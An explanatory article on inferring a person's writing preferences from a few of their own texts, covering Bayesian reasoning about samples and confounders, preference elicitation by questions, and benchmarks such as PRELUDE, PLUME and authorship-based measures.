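# Inferring a Person's Writing Preferences from a Few of Their Own Examples

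## The task and the ideas it rests on

A language model is a computer program that writes text, and by default it writes in much the same way for everyone. Inferring a person's writing preferences means working out, from a few of their own texts, how a model should write on their behalf. Suppose a project manager supplies five emails they have sent and wants a draft of a sixth, declining a meeting invitation. None of the five opens with "I hope this finds you well". They put the request in the first line, run to sixty or seventy words and end with a single initial. A good draft would do the same, although the manager never listed these habits and none of the five emails turns anyone down.

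### What a language model computes

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one, appends it and computes the probabilities again, and in this way a text grows from left to right. The text that goes in is the prompt, x, and the text that comes out is y. If y consists of the tokens t_1 to t_m, its probability is a product:

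π(y | x) = π(t_1 | x) × π(t_2 | x, t_1) × … × π(t_m | x, t_1, …, t_{m−1})

So π is a probability distribution over all possible texts, given a prompt. For the manager's sixth email, an ordinary model might put a lot of probability on drafts that open with a pleasantry and very little on a sixty-word draft signed "R". Personalisation shifts probability from the first kind of draft towards the second.

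One way to move it is to change the weights, the numbers inside the model that determine how a prompt turns into probabilities. GPT-3, which Brown, Mann and colleagues introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), had 175 billion of them. Training sets their values. The usual objective, as Xiao and Zhu explain in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), is maximum likelihood: training adjusts the weights until the texts in the training collection get as high a total log-probability as possible. Fine-tuning continues this process on a much smaller set of chosen examples. In supervised fine-tuning each example pairs a prompt with a desired response, and only the tokens of the response count. With θ for the weights, x_i for the task behind the manager's i-th email and w_i for the email itself, fine-tuning on the five emails means looking for the θ that maximises

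log π_θ(w_1 | x_1) + log π_θ(w_2 | x_2) + … + log π_θ(w_5 | x_5)

The other way is to leave the weights alone and change the prompt. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt containing worked examples of a task followed by a new case, and the model continued the pattern, which they called in-context learning. They typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into a prompt of 2,048 tokens, when fine-tuning usually took thousands or more. They left open whether a model learns a new task this way or recognises one from its training. The difference could matter for writing style, because the training data will include plenty of writing by terse managers but perhaps none by anyone with a given person's odder habits.

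### The problem in symbols

Call the person u and their preferences p_u. The person wrote texts w_1 to w_n for tasks x_1 to x_n, and each pair (x_i, w_i) is a demonstration. The learner, or inference method, receives these pairs but never p_u, and must write a text for a new task x_{n+1}. In the low-data regime, n is between about one and ten. A person may word the same email differently each time, so we represent their writing as a distribution π_u(y | x) over the texts y that u might write for task x. The manager's five emails are five draws from π_u, one for each task.

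Researchers define p_u differently. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, treat it as a list of written statements such as "use emojis". Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, treat it as a reward function r(x, y) that measures how well text y suits the person for task x. They assume that the person's own way of writing earns the highest expected reward. This must be false for some people. Someone who rambles may want crisp emails, in which case their demonstrations show how they usually write rather than what they prefer.

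*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) gives a looser account, in which people may be unaware of some of their preferences, may act against them, and may hold different ones in different settings, such as preferring an informal style with family and a formal one with colleagues. Strictly speaking, p_u therefore depends on the task as well as the person, so five emails to colleagues are weak evidence of how someone would want to write to their sister.

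Experiments usually remove these complications. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had a second language model, GPT-4o, play the person. They gave this simulated user a fixed list of preferences for each kind of task, and it wrote its texts accordingly. The learner never received the list, so the researchers could compare it with what the learner had inferred. In such a set-up, p_u exists as a text because somebody typed it. A real manager has no such document and might get it wrong if asked to write one. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) collected 750 pairwise choices from 50 people about when they wanted AI help with drafting. Participants ranked urgency first among their reasons, but it did not predict their choices, which mostly followed how much effort composing took. The study concerns when people want help, not how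 they want a text to sound, so it bears on style only by analogy.

### Recovering the preferences and reproducing the writing

A learner can try to recover the preferences, by producing a description in words that matches p_u, or to reproduce the writing, by producing a text for a new task that could have come from π_u. It is easy to mistake success at one for success at the other.

Robotics researchers have long had the same two aims. Behavioural cloning trains a system to act as a demonstrator acted, and supervised fine-tuning on a person's texts is behavioural cloning applied to writing. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward function behind the actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls this second problem ill-posed, because several reward functions can lead to the same best behaviour. The manager's emails, for example, fit a taste for brevity and a wish to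 spend little time on email equally well. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) proposes choosing between the two methods by whether the reward function or the behaviour is simpler to describe. For writing, a description of preferences such as "brief, request first, no pleasantries" is very short, but it leaves out word choice, rhythm and most of what a colleague would recognise.

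Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues measured the two results separately. One score rated how similar the inferred description was to the hidden list. The other rated how well new texts complied with each item on the list, from −2 to +2. Putting the demonstrations in the prompt scored 1.37 for writing but 0.00 for description, because that method doesn't produce one. Their own method, PROSE, which infers a description and writes from it, scored 1.49 for description and 1.07 for writing. A version of the earlier method CIPHER scored almost the same for description, 1.46, but only 0.09 for writing. Much of that gap in writing seems to come from the wording of the prompts, since a rebuilt equivalent of CIPHER with PROSE's prompts scored 0.74 for writing, though its description score fell to 1.34. These scores are averages over four models. With GPT-4o alone, PROSE scored slightly higher for writing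 than the demonstrations did, 1.35 to 1.32.

A description of a person's preferences can also be correct but too vague to be useful. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) analysed the work of 30 people who revised a series of ten machine-written summaries. In one condition, the system kept a running list of inferred preferences and correctly noted that the user had shortened the summary significantly. Later summaries were no shorter, because the note didn't include the summary's length before and after the edit.

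Other work gives the model no instructions about style. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), the model gets a few samples by an everyday author and a summary of the content, and has to write a text that matches the author's voice.

The manager may be content to send a draft that differs from the email they would have written. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to edit AI drafts of things like wedding vows and apology letters until the drafts sounded like them. Participants rated the edited texts as no less representative of their style than texts they had written alone, but an automatic measure of style put the edited texts closer to AI writing than to the participants' own. Baumler and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may respond to features that people do not care about.

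If the manager just wants the sixth email, only the writing matters. The description is useful when the manager wants to check what the system has inferred, correct it, or use it for another kind of text.

### Where the learning can be kept

Whatever a method extracts from the five emails has to sit somewhere until the sixth task arrives. There are three main places:

- In the prompt: the five emails and their tasks precede the new task every time, and the model computes π(y | x_1, w_1, …, x_5, w_5, x_6) with its weights unchanged.
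- In the weights: further training on the emails turns θ into a new θ′ for this person, and the model computes π_θ′(y | x_6).
- In a written description: a model first turns the emails into a short text d about how the person wants things written, and then computes π(y | d, x_6).

The description also ends up in a prompt, but a person can read and change it. Changing the weights need not mean changing all of them. *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several lighter options, including low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In a less common arrangement, *PrefReward* (2026) keeps a person's preferences in a readable matrix of numbers that steers the choice of tokens during writing, without training the model.

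Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, sees prompts and weights as complementary, with prompts serving the needs of the moment and weights holding stable long-term preferences. One argument for weights is that a long history doesn't fit in a prompt and has to be summarised, which loses detail. Five short emails fit easily, so that argument doesn't apply to them. They may also be too little to train on, since *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training methods need substantial data from each user and risk overfitting, that is, memorising the examples instead of learning what they have in common. Gao and colleagues add two objections that apply regardless of the number of examples. A separately trained model for each of millions of users is expensive, and fine-tuning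 may undo the safety testing that the original model went through.

### Why ordinary preference training does not fit one person

Companies already train their models on human preferences, which raises the question of why the same procedure would not work for the manager. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the answers. Contractors then ranked the model's alternative outputs for about 33,000 prompts. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which output people will prefer, and then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs with high predicted reward.

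In its usual form the reward model takes the probability that people prefer text y to text y′ to be

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The reward r depends on the task and the text, but not on u. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, the formula assumes that all annotators share one underlying preference. Gârbacea gives the example of a crowd in which 60% prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. The single reward that best fits their choices favours directness by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The number would be the same if every person chose directness six times in ten, so the formula does not distinguish firm disagreement between people from a mild preference they all share. Training on this reward moves the model towards directness for everyone.

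Averaging people's preferences does less harm where they agree. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors who had contributed no training data preferred the trained model at about the same rate as those who had, so preferences learned from some people carry over to others. Most people want a model to follow instructions and not to invent facts. But they disagree about how to open an email. The same opening can seem courteous to one person and padded to another, and an average of their preferences suits neither.

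Replacing r with a personal r_u would avoid the averaging, but one person could not supply enough data to train it. Shaikh and colleagues say training usually takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of comparisons, and they call even thousands infeasible for one user. At a minute each, a thousand comparisons would take the manager almost seventeen hours. The five emails are finished texts and contain no comparisons, so a method for this situation has to learn from texts like these.

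Such methods date mostly from 2024. In April of that year, Gao and colleagues proposed learning from the edits people already make when a draft does not suit them. Their method, CIPHER, infers a description of the person's preferences from each correction. The same year, Shaikh and colleagues introduced DITTO, which learns from demonstrations instead. It trains the model's weights on fewer than ten texts, treating each as better than anything the model writes itself. In October, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024), in *PREDICT*, used demonstrations to infer descriptions, partly because a draft influences the person editing it. PROSE followed in 2025, inferring its descriptions from samples that the user writes without seeing any draft. Gröner and Chiou find the worry about influence plausible, but they object that making people write from scratch is likely to worsen their experience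 of the tool. This objection does not apply when the samples already exist, as they do in the manager's sent folder.

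## What a few examples can reveal, and which ones to collect

The manager's five emails are all short, all put the request first and all went to colleagues. A learner has to work out which of these features the manager wants in the sixth email and which just happened. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the weight that the emails should carry:

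P(p | w_1, …, w_n) ∝ P(p) × P(w_1 | p) × … × P(w_n | p)

Here p is one candidate account of the person's preferences. The prior, P(p), is how probable that account was before the learner read anything by this person. Each likelihood, P(w_i | p), is the probability that someone with those preferences would write w_i when given task x_i. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the learner computes the right-hand side for every candidate and scales the results to add up to one.

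### Five short emails

Take one candidate, "wants short sentences", and some invented numbers. One person in five wants short sentences. Someone who does will write a short-sentenced email nine times in ten, and anyone else will do so three times in ten. After one short-sentenced email, the probability that the manager wants short sentences is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 43%

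Each further email of the same kind triples the odds, because 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. The probability is 69% after two such emails, 87% after three and 98% after five. On these numbers, a handful of texts is enough to be nearly certain about a single habit.

The prior usually comes from what other people want. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that 46% of users dislike emoji in AI responses, while only 9% prefer shorter responses. With a prior of 9% instead of 20%, one short-sentenced email raises the probability to 23%, and five raise it to 96%, so the prior matters a good deal at first but very little by the fifth email. The responses people like to read are also only a rough guide to how they want their own emails to look.

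Inferring preferences is harder when the learner doesn't know which habit to look for. Suppose it checks 100 possible habits that the manager doesn't care about, each of which appears in 30% of anyone's texts. On average, 30 of them will appear in a single email, nine in both of two emails, and only 0.24 in all five. A learner with one email will therefore mistake dozens of coincidences for preferences. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' method sometimes inferred preferences such as "include personal details about characters", which fitted only one particular article. Checking each inferred preference against the person's other texts removes many of these errors.

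### Causes that the samples share

The multiplication in Bayes' rule assumes that the emails are independent once p is fixed. Suppose instead that the manager typed all five on a phone, and that people typing on a phone write short sentences nine times in ten, whatever they prefer. Each email then multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.9 = 1. After five emails the probability is still 20%, because the phone accounts for the short sentences as well as a preference does.

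Usually the learner will not know about the phone. Say there is a 30% chance that all five emails came from one. Someone without the preference then produces five short-sentenced emails with probability

0.3 × 0.9^5 + 0.7 × 0.3^5 ≈ 0.179

against 0.9^5 ≈ 0.590 for someone with it, and the answer comes out at 45%. Five emails are now worth barely more than one was in the simple sum. More of the same would hardly help, since fifty emails from the same uncertain source would still leave the probability below 46%. But one extra short-sentenced email that the manager certainly wrote at a desk would raise it from 45% to 71%.

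The phone is a confounder, something other than the preference that shapes the texts and stays the same across the samples. Topic is another. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' method wrongly inferred that a simulated user wanted summaries to "highlight internal conflict", which related to the content of many of the forum posts in the task. Comparing samples does little to prevent this kind of error, because they share the topic too.

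Occasion and audience confound the inference in the same way. Five emails sent during one difficult week could make anyone seem curt. Gârbacea notes that the same person may want different responses when casually exploring a subject and when making a critical decision. *PrefDisco* (2025), a benchmark for finding out what people want from an explanation, defines preferences separately for each problem. In its example, someone facing a medical emergency may want plain language that puts clarity before technical detail.

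Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed how 1,396 people rated 29,347 AI responses, over a median of six conversations each. People generally rated longer responses higher, especially when the topic was controversial. Individuals differed in how much they rewarded length, and these differences were stable. For most features, though, the weight people gave them varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights from two random halves of their conversations, the two sets correlated at only 0.02 on average. I expect six texts by a person to be more informative than their ratings from six conversations, because an email shows its own length directly, while a score out of 100 doesn't show what earned it. Variation between occasions presumably affects both.

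### Several explanations for the same texts

Some ambiguities survive any number of samples of the same kind. If two preference lists p and p′ make every observed text equally probable, the likelihoods cancel and only the priors are left:

P(p | w_1, …, w_n) / P(p′ | w_1, …, w_n) = P(p) / P(p′)

Statisticians say that the data do not identify p. One of the hidden lists in Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' experiments included "write in the style of a tweet", and the method instead inferred items about emojis, brevity and one or two hashtags. The two lists lead to much the same summary of a forum post, so the difference hardly matters there. It would matter for a ten-page report, because a couple of hashtags would not make the report read like a tweet.

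An explanation that fits is also very easy to find. Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, studied this with abductive reasoning, which means inferring a hidden circumstance that would explain an outcome. They took pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people had preferred, and had language models describe a person who would prefer each. In one pair, somebody asks whether brownies would be okay for a school cake drive. The preferred response is a plain yes, which suits a person who values simplicity. The other response adds that the brownies may need individual packaging, which suits a practical person who wants to know the logistics.

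Balepur and colleagues tested the descriptions by checking whether GPT-4o could use them to pick the intended response. With descriptions written by Meta's Llama 405B, it picked correctly 91% of the time. Accuracy was only six percentage points lower for descriptions of people who would prefer the losing response than for descriptions of people who would prefer the winning one. A doctoral student who rated 80 descriptions from two models found both kinds plausible, but judged that people who would prefer the losing responses were rarer. This is what one would expect, though it is only one rater's judgment.

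In terms of Bayes' rule, an abductive explanation is a hypothesis about the person's preferences that has a high likelihood, meaning that it would make the examples probable. Finding one doesn't establish how common people with those preferences are, which is the prior, or how many other explanations fit equally well. A language model asked why a manager writes short emails will always give a sensible reason, and it would have given an equally sensible one for long emails. This is a reason to have the learner propose several explanations and look for a sample that would distinguish between them.

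### What people state and what they write

The learner could ask the manager. The answer, s, is more evidence, with its own likelihood, P(s | p). Suppose that, when asked how they like to write, 60% of people who want short sentences would mention it, and so would 10% of everyone else. If the manager mentions it, the odds that the manager wants short sentences rise sixfold, and the probability goes from 20% to 60% before the learner reads any emails. Because simulated users write from a fixed list, experiments with them can't show how far real people's statements differ from their writing.

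People's stated preferences can differ from their choices because people don't know all their own habits or the rules they apply. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), participants specified which email addresses a piece of software should accept. One wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu. In the data that Chen and colleagues analysed, participants first rated the importance of seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity. On average, these ratings did not predict how much participants rewarded the text features meant to capture those qualities, but they did predict a liking for models that other participants perceived as strong on the same qualities. The ratings were therefore more informative about impressions than about features that a program can count.

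Concrete requests were more useful. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, and their ratings of the seven relative priorities did not detectably improve that prediction. But the gain was tiny. None of the personal information that Chen and colleagues tried improved predictions of a person's higher-ranked response by more than 0.13 percentage points.

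A statement also needs interpreting. In *Let Me Clarify*, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) collected readings of 50 descriptions of school essays from 62 people. Some descriptions were specific, such as having an introduction, a body and a conclusion, and others were loose, such as being well argued. Descriptions that people judged looser drew a larger number of distinct readings, with a correlation of 0.73. Clarifying dialogues reduced looseness by 1.94 points on a five-point scale, but a contradictory remark late in a dialogue undid the improvement. If the manager says "keep it professional", the learner still has to work out most of what that means.

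People may also want to write differently from how they do. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* describes a learner who keeps requesting direct answers about a new subject, although hints would help them learn better, and raises the question of what a system should do with patterns that people show but might not endorse on reflection. The samples may also all have been written for one audience, while a general statement of someone's preferences covers every audience.

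When a manager's stated preferences conflict with their examples, one argument for treating the statement as the standard is that the draft goes out in the manager's name, so the manager decides how it reads. People can also use a statement to describe an aim that none of their past texts meet, or to rule out accidents such as typing errors, which they may make in every email without wanting a model to reproduce them.

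One argument for relying on the manager's sent emails is that they contain far more detail than a stated preference, including connectives and paragraph lengths that no one would think to list. They were also written for real situations like the one the next email will address, while a general statement isn't tied to any particular situation. If the aim is a draft that colleagues will take for the manager's own, the sent emails are almost by definition the better standard.

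I think a person's stated preference should take priority over their examples when it is concrete and they have seen how following it changes a draft. "No more than five sentences" can then override five long emails, but "clear and engaging" is too vague to override anything. For preferences the person didn't mention, their writing is the only evidence.

### Ways to collect the evidence

Existing texts take the person almost no effort to provide, and nobody wrote them with the learner in mind. But the person or the program picks whatever is at hand, which tends to mean recent messages on one subject to one group of people. Some may be templates or contain sentences written by a colleague or an AI tool.

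Texts written for the purpose avoid this because the organiser can set tasks that deliberately vary topic and audience. However, they take effort to produce, and people may write more carefully than usual when they know the text will serve as a model, which would make the samples unrepresentative of their ordinary writing.

Editing a model's draft takes less work than writing from scratch, but the draft anchors the person, who keeps things they would never have written. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues give an example with a simulated user who preferred a style for young children. The draft summarized an encyclopedia article about hot dogs in question-and-answer form, because the system had wrongly inferred that the user liked that form. The simulated user changed the wording, calling the hot dog "a yummy snack", but left all four questions in place. When asked to write its own summary, it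 used no questions. A learner that treated the edited text as a demonstration would have counted the remaining questions as evidence that the user liked them.

Gröner and Chiou saw something similar in people. In the condition where the system kept a list of inferred preferences, all eight participants seem to have mostly cut sentences from the drafts and rephrased little or nothing. They were told not to take too long over each summary, so this may be partly due to haste. It is still realistic, because people edit drafts to save time.

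The learner can allow for anchoring by conditioning on the draft, d, using P(w | p, d) in place of P(w | p). The person's edits are then good evidence of their preferences, but the text they left alone is weak evidence, since they may have liked it or merely tolerated it. In the extreme case the person edits nothing, which Gröner and Chiou note can mean either that the summary was good or that the reader was lazy.

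A learner that asks questions can target what it does not know. Li and colleagues compared questions with other methods in an experiment with 388 participants, who had five minutes each. GPT-4 asked some participants one of three kinds of question: invented cases to judge, yes-or-no questions, or open-ended questions. The others wrote a paragraph describing their preferences or labelled existing examples. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new cases. The questions did better than the self-written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when speed also counted. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraphs in every domain, though not always by a statistically significant margin. Participants found answering questions no more demanding than writing the paragraph, and their later judgements showed no sign that the questions had shifted their preferences.

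The tasks were recommending articles, judging when it is ethical to steal bread, and validating email addresses. None involved writing style, which people may find harder to answer questions about, but the underlying problem is the same. In Li and colleagues' example, a reader who says they enjoy tennis articles may follow the professional circuit or want to improve their own serve. Asking the reader one question settles which it is, while seeing several more tennis articles they enjoyed might not.

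Later work tries to make the questioning less haphazard. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) trains models to ask step by step. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) shows the person pairs of candidate responses and asks which is better, instead of asking open questions. These questions are easy to answer, but the person can only choose among texts the model has generated. Holter and colleagues have a model generate ten readings of a vague description, measure how much they differ, and ask for clarification only if they differ a lot.

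CAPE, from *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026), makes the most explicit use of Bayes' rule. It learns from other people's complete profiles how preferences go together, then updates its estimate of a new person's preferences after each answer. It can choose the next question by expected information gain, which is the current uncertainty about the person minus the average uncertainty expected to remain after the answer. On a scale where 0% is a generic response and 100% is a response written using the person's full profile, CAPE reached 80.8% after five questions, compared with 68.5% for a model trained to ask questions by reinforcement learning.

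These were simulated users with preferences about how to explain medical, mathematical and everyday problems. The more informative comparison is with a baseline that asked nothing and assumed average preferences. By my calculation from the published scores, it reached 75.5%, so five well-chosen questions added about five points. Badly chosen questions can do harm. Bose and colleagues cite a finding from *PrefDisco* that 29% of leading models' attempts to elicit preferences left the response worse aligned than a generic one.

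Information gain can rank samples as well as questions. In the manager example, the initial uncertainty about whether the manager prefers short sentences is 0.72 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Reading one email written at a desk would remove 0.18 bits on average, and reading one typed on the phone would remove none. Once the learner has the five emails of unknown origin, the best step is to ask whether the manager typed them on a phone. The answer moves the probability from 45% to either 20% or 98%, and reading more emails from the same batch could not do this.

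### Choosing a varied set

Tests of which examples work best in a prompt come later, but the reasoning so far already supports some rules for collecting them.

- Fix what the drafts are for, and vary the rest. If the manager wants help with emails to colleagues, all the samples should be emails to colleagues, on different subjects, from different weeks and devices, and to more than one person.
- Collect a separate set for each audience whose emails should sound different.
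- Record the circumstances next to each text: who it was for, what prompted it, and whether the person was in a hurry. A note of a few words lets the learner discount the phone.
- Include an exception if there is one. A long email from someone who usually writes short ones shows where the habit stops, and five near-identical texts are worth little more than one.
- Leave out templates, passages by other people and text that began as an AI draft, or mark which parts the person wrote.
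- Let the person remove any sample that they would not want a model to imitate. This takes a minute and brings their own judgement in without requiring them to describe their style.
- Spend any remaining effort on one or two concrete questions about things the samples leave open. None of the manager's five emails turns anyone down, so the useful question is whether they give a reason when they decline a meeting.

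## Measuring success

A draft written for someone can succeed by doing what that person wants or by reading as though they wrote it. Researchers measure the first by checking the draft against a list of the person's stated preferences. Most of these studies use simulated users because the check requires such a list. Researchers measure the second with tools from authorship analysis, the study of who wrote a text. These tools require only more texts by the same person, so they also work for people who have never described their style.

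### PRELUDE: counting the user's edits

Gao and colleagues built a benchmark called PRELUDE to test CIPHER, their method of learning from edits. In each of 200 rounds, a model summarises a document or turns some notes into an email, and GPT-4, playing the user, edits the result. The simulated user's preferences depend on the kind of source, and there are five kinds for summaries and four for emails. An email about a personal problem, for instance, should be informal, conversational and short, with no closing. The model doesn't have access to the preferences or the kind of source.

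GPT-4 first checks whether the draft satisfies the list, and edits the draft only if it does not. Gao and colleagues added this check because GPT-4, when prompted only to edit, always changed something, even in drafts that already satisfied the list.

The score for a round is the Levenshtein distance between the draft and the edited version, which is the smallest number of tokens that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. A lower score is better. Deleting "I hope this finds you well." adds about seven. A model that learned nothing scored 31,103 over 200 emails, or about 156 tokens per email. With the true list of preferences in its prompt, the model scored about nine tokens per email.

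PRELUDE's other main score, accuracy, applies to methods that write a preference description. It is the share of rounds in which the description is more similar to the true preference list for that kind of source than to any other list. The comparison uses BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are. Guessing would score 20% for summaries and 25% for emails.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found several faults in this design:

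- The lists overlap. "Short", "brief" or "concise" appears in four of the five summary lists.
- Some items, such as "clear", describe what a model does anyway, and others, such as "skillful foreshadowing", are too vague to have much effect.
- The lists are unequal. One has six items and another is just "question answering style".
- An acceptable draft costs nothing, so a method gets no credit for improving it. A draft that meets two-thirds of the list may cost the same as one that meets all of it.
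- The draft influences the user who edits it, as with the hot dog summary that kept its questions.

The scores themselves can be misleading. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise the hot dog article twice as a haiku and once as a plain sentence. The two haiku were 17 edits apart, but one of them was only 16 edits from the plain sentence, so two texts that followed the same instruction scored as less alike than two that followed different ones. Accuracy was just as misleading on PRELUDE's emails, where the descriptions inferred by PROSE scored 1% and an empty description scored 25%, even though the drafts written from PROSE's descriptions followed the true lists better.

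### PLUME: writing separately

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues developed PLUME to replace PRELUDE, keeping its tasks but dropping the editing. The simulated user, now GPT-4o, and the model each write their own summary or email from the same material. The model then learns from the user's version, a demonstration that no draft has influenced. PLUME also identifies the user to the model, so the model has to infer only the preferences and not the kind of source as well.

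The new lists have four items each, with as little overlap as possible. One user wants emails that are blatantly sarcastic, full of hyperbole, informal, and written in the third person. These preferences are deliberately unusual, so that a model cannot satisfy them by accident. On a scale from −2 to +2, emails written with no knowledge of the preferences averaged 0.86 on PRELUDE and −0.91 on PLUME. Apple's *PROSE* code repository includes PLUME, so other researchers can rerun it with more ordinary preferences.

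PLUME has two main measures, and a judge model, again GPT-4o, produces both. For preference similarity, the judge compares the inferred description with the true list and rates the match from 0, not at all similar, to 4, extremely similar. For per-component match, or PPCM, the judge reads the draft and checks it against one true preference at a time. It gives +2 if the draft clearly exhibits the preference, 0 if it neither exhibits nor contradicts it, and −2 if it clearly contradicts it. With k preferences p_1 to p_k and a draft y,

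PPCM(y) = (1/k) × [judge(p_1, y) + … + judge(p_k, y)]

Suppose the manager's list has four preferences, which are to put the request first, leave out pleasantries, stay under seventy words and sign with an initial. A draft that clearly meets the first two, runs slightly over seventy words and ends with a full name might score +2, +2, −1 and −2. These scores add up to 1, so its PPCM is 1/4, or 0.25.

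PPCM scores a draft only on the listed preferences. A draft could follow all four, add three habits the manager hates, and still score 2, even if it accepted the meeting the manager wanted to decline. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They note that their measures do not reliably detect irrelevant preferences in an inferred description, even though removing them makes the description shorter and arguably better.

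### Do the two measures agree?

Drafts written from a more accurate description of a user's preferences should suit that user better. If they don't, the benchmark is badly measuring either the description's accuracy or how well the drafts suit the user, or both. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested this by giving models every subset of each list of true preferences, including the empty and full lists (16 subsets for a list of four). Each model then wrote five texts, and the researchers calculated how strongly the description scores correlated with the writing scores.

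| Pair of measures | PRELUDE | PRELUDE without editing | PLUME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and edit distance | −0.43 | −0.09 | 0.01 |
| Preference similarity and PPCM | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Length of description and PPCM | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.71 |

A lower edit distance is better, so the first row should be negative. On PLUME, the new pair correlates at 0.73, while PRELUDE's original pair shows essentially no correlation, at 0.01. This comparison is a little unfair to the original pair, which was designed for a user who edits. On PRELUDE itself, the two pairs do about equally well, at −0.43 for the original and 0.42 for the new. The improvement to 0.73 required both the new measures and the new lists.

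The bottom row shows that the number of characters in a description predicts PPCM almost as well as the judge's similarity score does. This is because every description in the test was a piece of the true list, so a longer one always contained more correct preferences. Unlike these, real inferred descriptions include wrong preferences and put correct ones in different words, so 0.73 may not carry over to them.

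Sixteen people also compared texts from PROSE combined with demonstrations against texts from two rival methods. They preferred the combination 69% of the time over the rival with a similar PPCM score, and 92% of the time over the rival with a much worse one. These preferences fit the PPCM ranking, though each comparison had only 20 items.

### The normalised score

A PPCM of 0.42 means little by itself. To interpret it, one needs to know how well a model does with no knowledge of the preferences, s_none, and how well it does with the true list in its prompt, s_oracle. The normalised score places a result s between them:

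normalised score = (s − s_none) / (s_oracle − s_none)

Averaged over PLUME's two tasks and four writing models, s_none is −1.00 and s_oracle is 1.83. A PPCM of 0.42 is therefore

(0.42 + 1.00) / (1.83 + 1.00) = 1.42 / 2.83 ≈ 50%

A PPCM of 0, the midpoint of the judge's scale, becomes 35% on the normalised scale. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues write that one method outperforms another by 33%, they mean 33 points on that normalised scale.

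An error in the judge's average changes the normalised score more when the two ends of the scale are closer together. An error of 0.1 moves the score by 3.5 points on PLUME, but by 14 points on PRELUDE's emails, where the ends are 0.86 and 1.57. Small errors therefore look like large differences between methods when a benchmark's preferences match the model's defaults.

The meaning of a score also depends on what counts as zero. On a similar scale used by Bose and colleagues, assuming average preferences scored well above 50%, so a score of 50% can be good or poor depending on how unusual the person's preferences are.

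### Passing as the person's own writing

Authorship attribution is the task of choosing the most likely author of a text from a set of candidates. To use it on a draft, researchers train a classifier on texts by many people, including the person the draft is supposed to imitate, and check whether it picks that person. *Catch Me If You Can?* counted an attribution as correct if the right author was among the classifier's top five choices. On real news articles by 50 journalists, the classifier was correct 95% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

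The same classifiers show how much attribution depends on topic. Four language models wrote articles from a content summary, without seeing any of the journalist's writing. The classifiers put the right journalist in the top five for 84% to 88% of them, most likely because each journalist covers different subjects. Adding five examples to the prompt raised this by only two to seven percentage points. On blogs, whose authors' subjects presumably overlap more, the figure without examples was 16% to 20%. Anyone using attribution should also score drafts written without examples, and count only the gain from adding examples as evidence of style.

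Authorship verification needs only two texts and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the same person wrote both. It would compare the draft of the manager's sixth email with a real email the manager wrote. Topic causes the same problem here. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, the verifier judged that the journalist had written 93% to 94% of the news articles generated without examples. Each covered the same content as the real article it was paired with. For blogs, the figure was only 8% to 10%.

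Some verifiers, such as the one in *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024), mask the topic words in each text before measuring how far apart two texts are. That verifier uses the median distance between pairs in the training data as its cut-off, and counts any closer pair as the work of one author. This cut-off suits data in which about half the pairs share an author. With a different mix, it would give the wrong number of matches.

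### Learned style embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, arranged so that similar texts get similar numbers. LUAR, short for Learning Universal Authorship Representations, is one of the most widely used style embeddings. Its developers trained it on posts from Reddit, a discussion website. Training pulls the embeddings of texts by the same author together and pushes those of different authors apart. To compare a draft with the manager's emails, one takes the cosine of the angle between their embeddings u and v:

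similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

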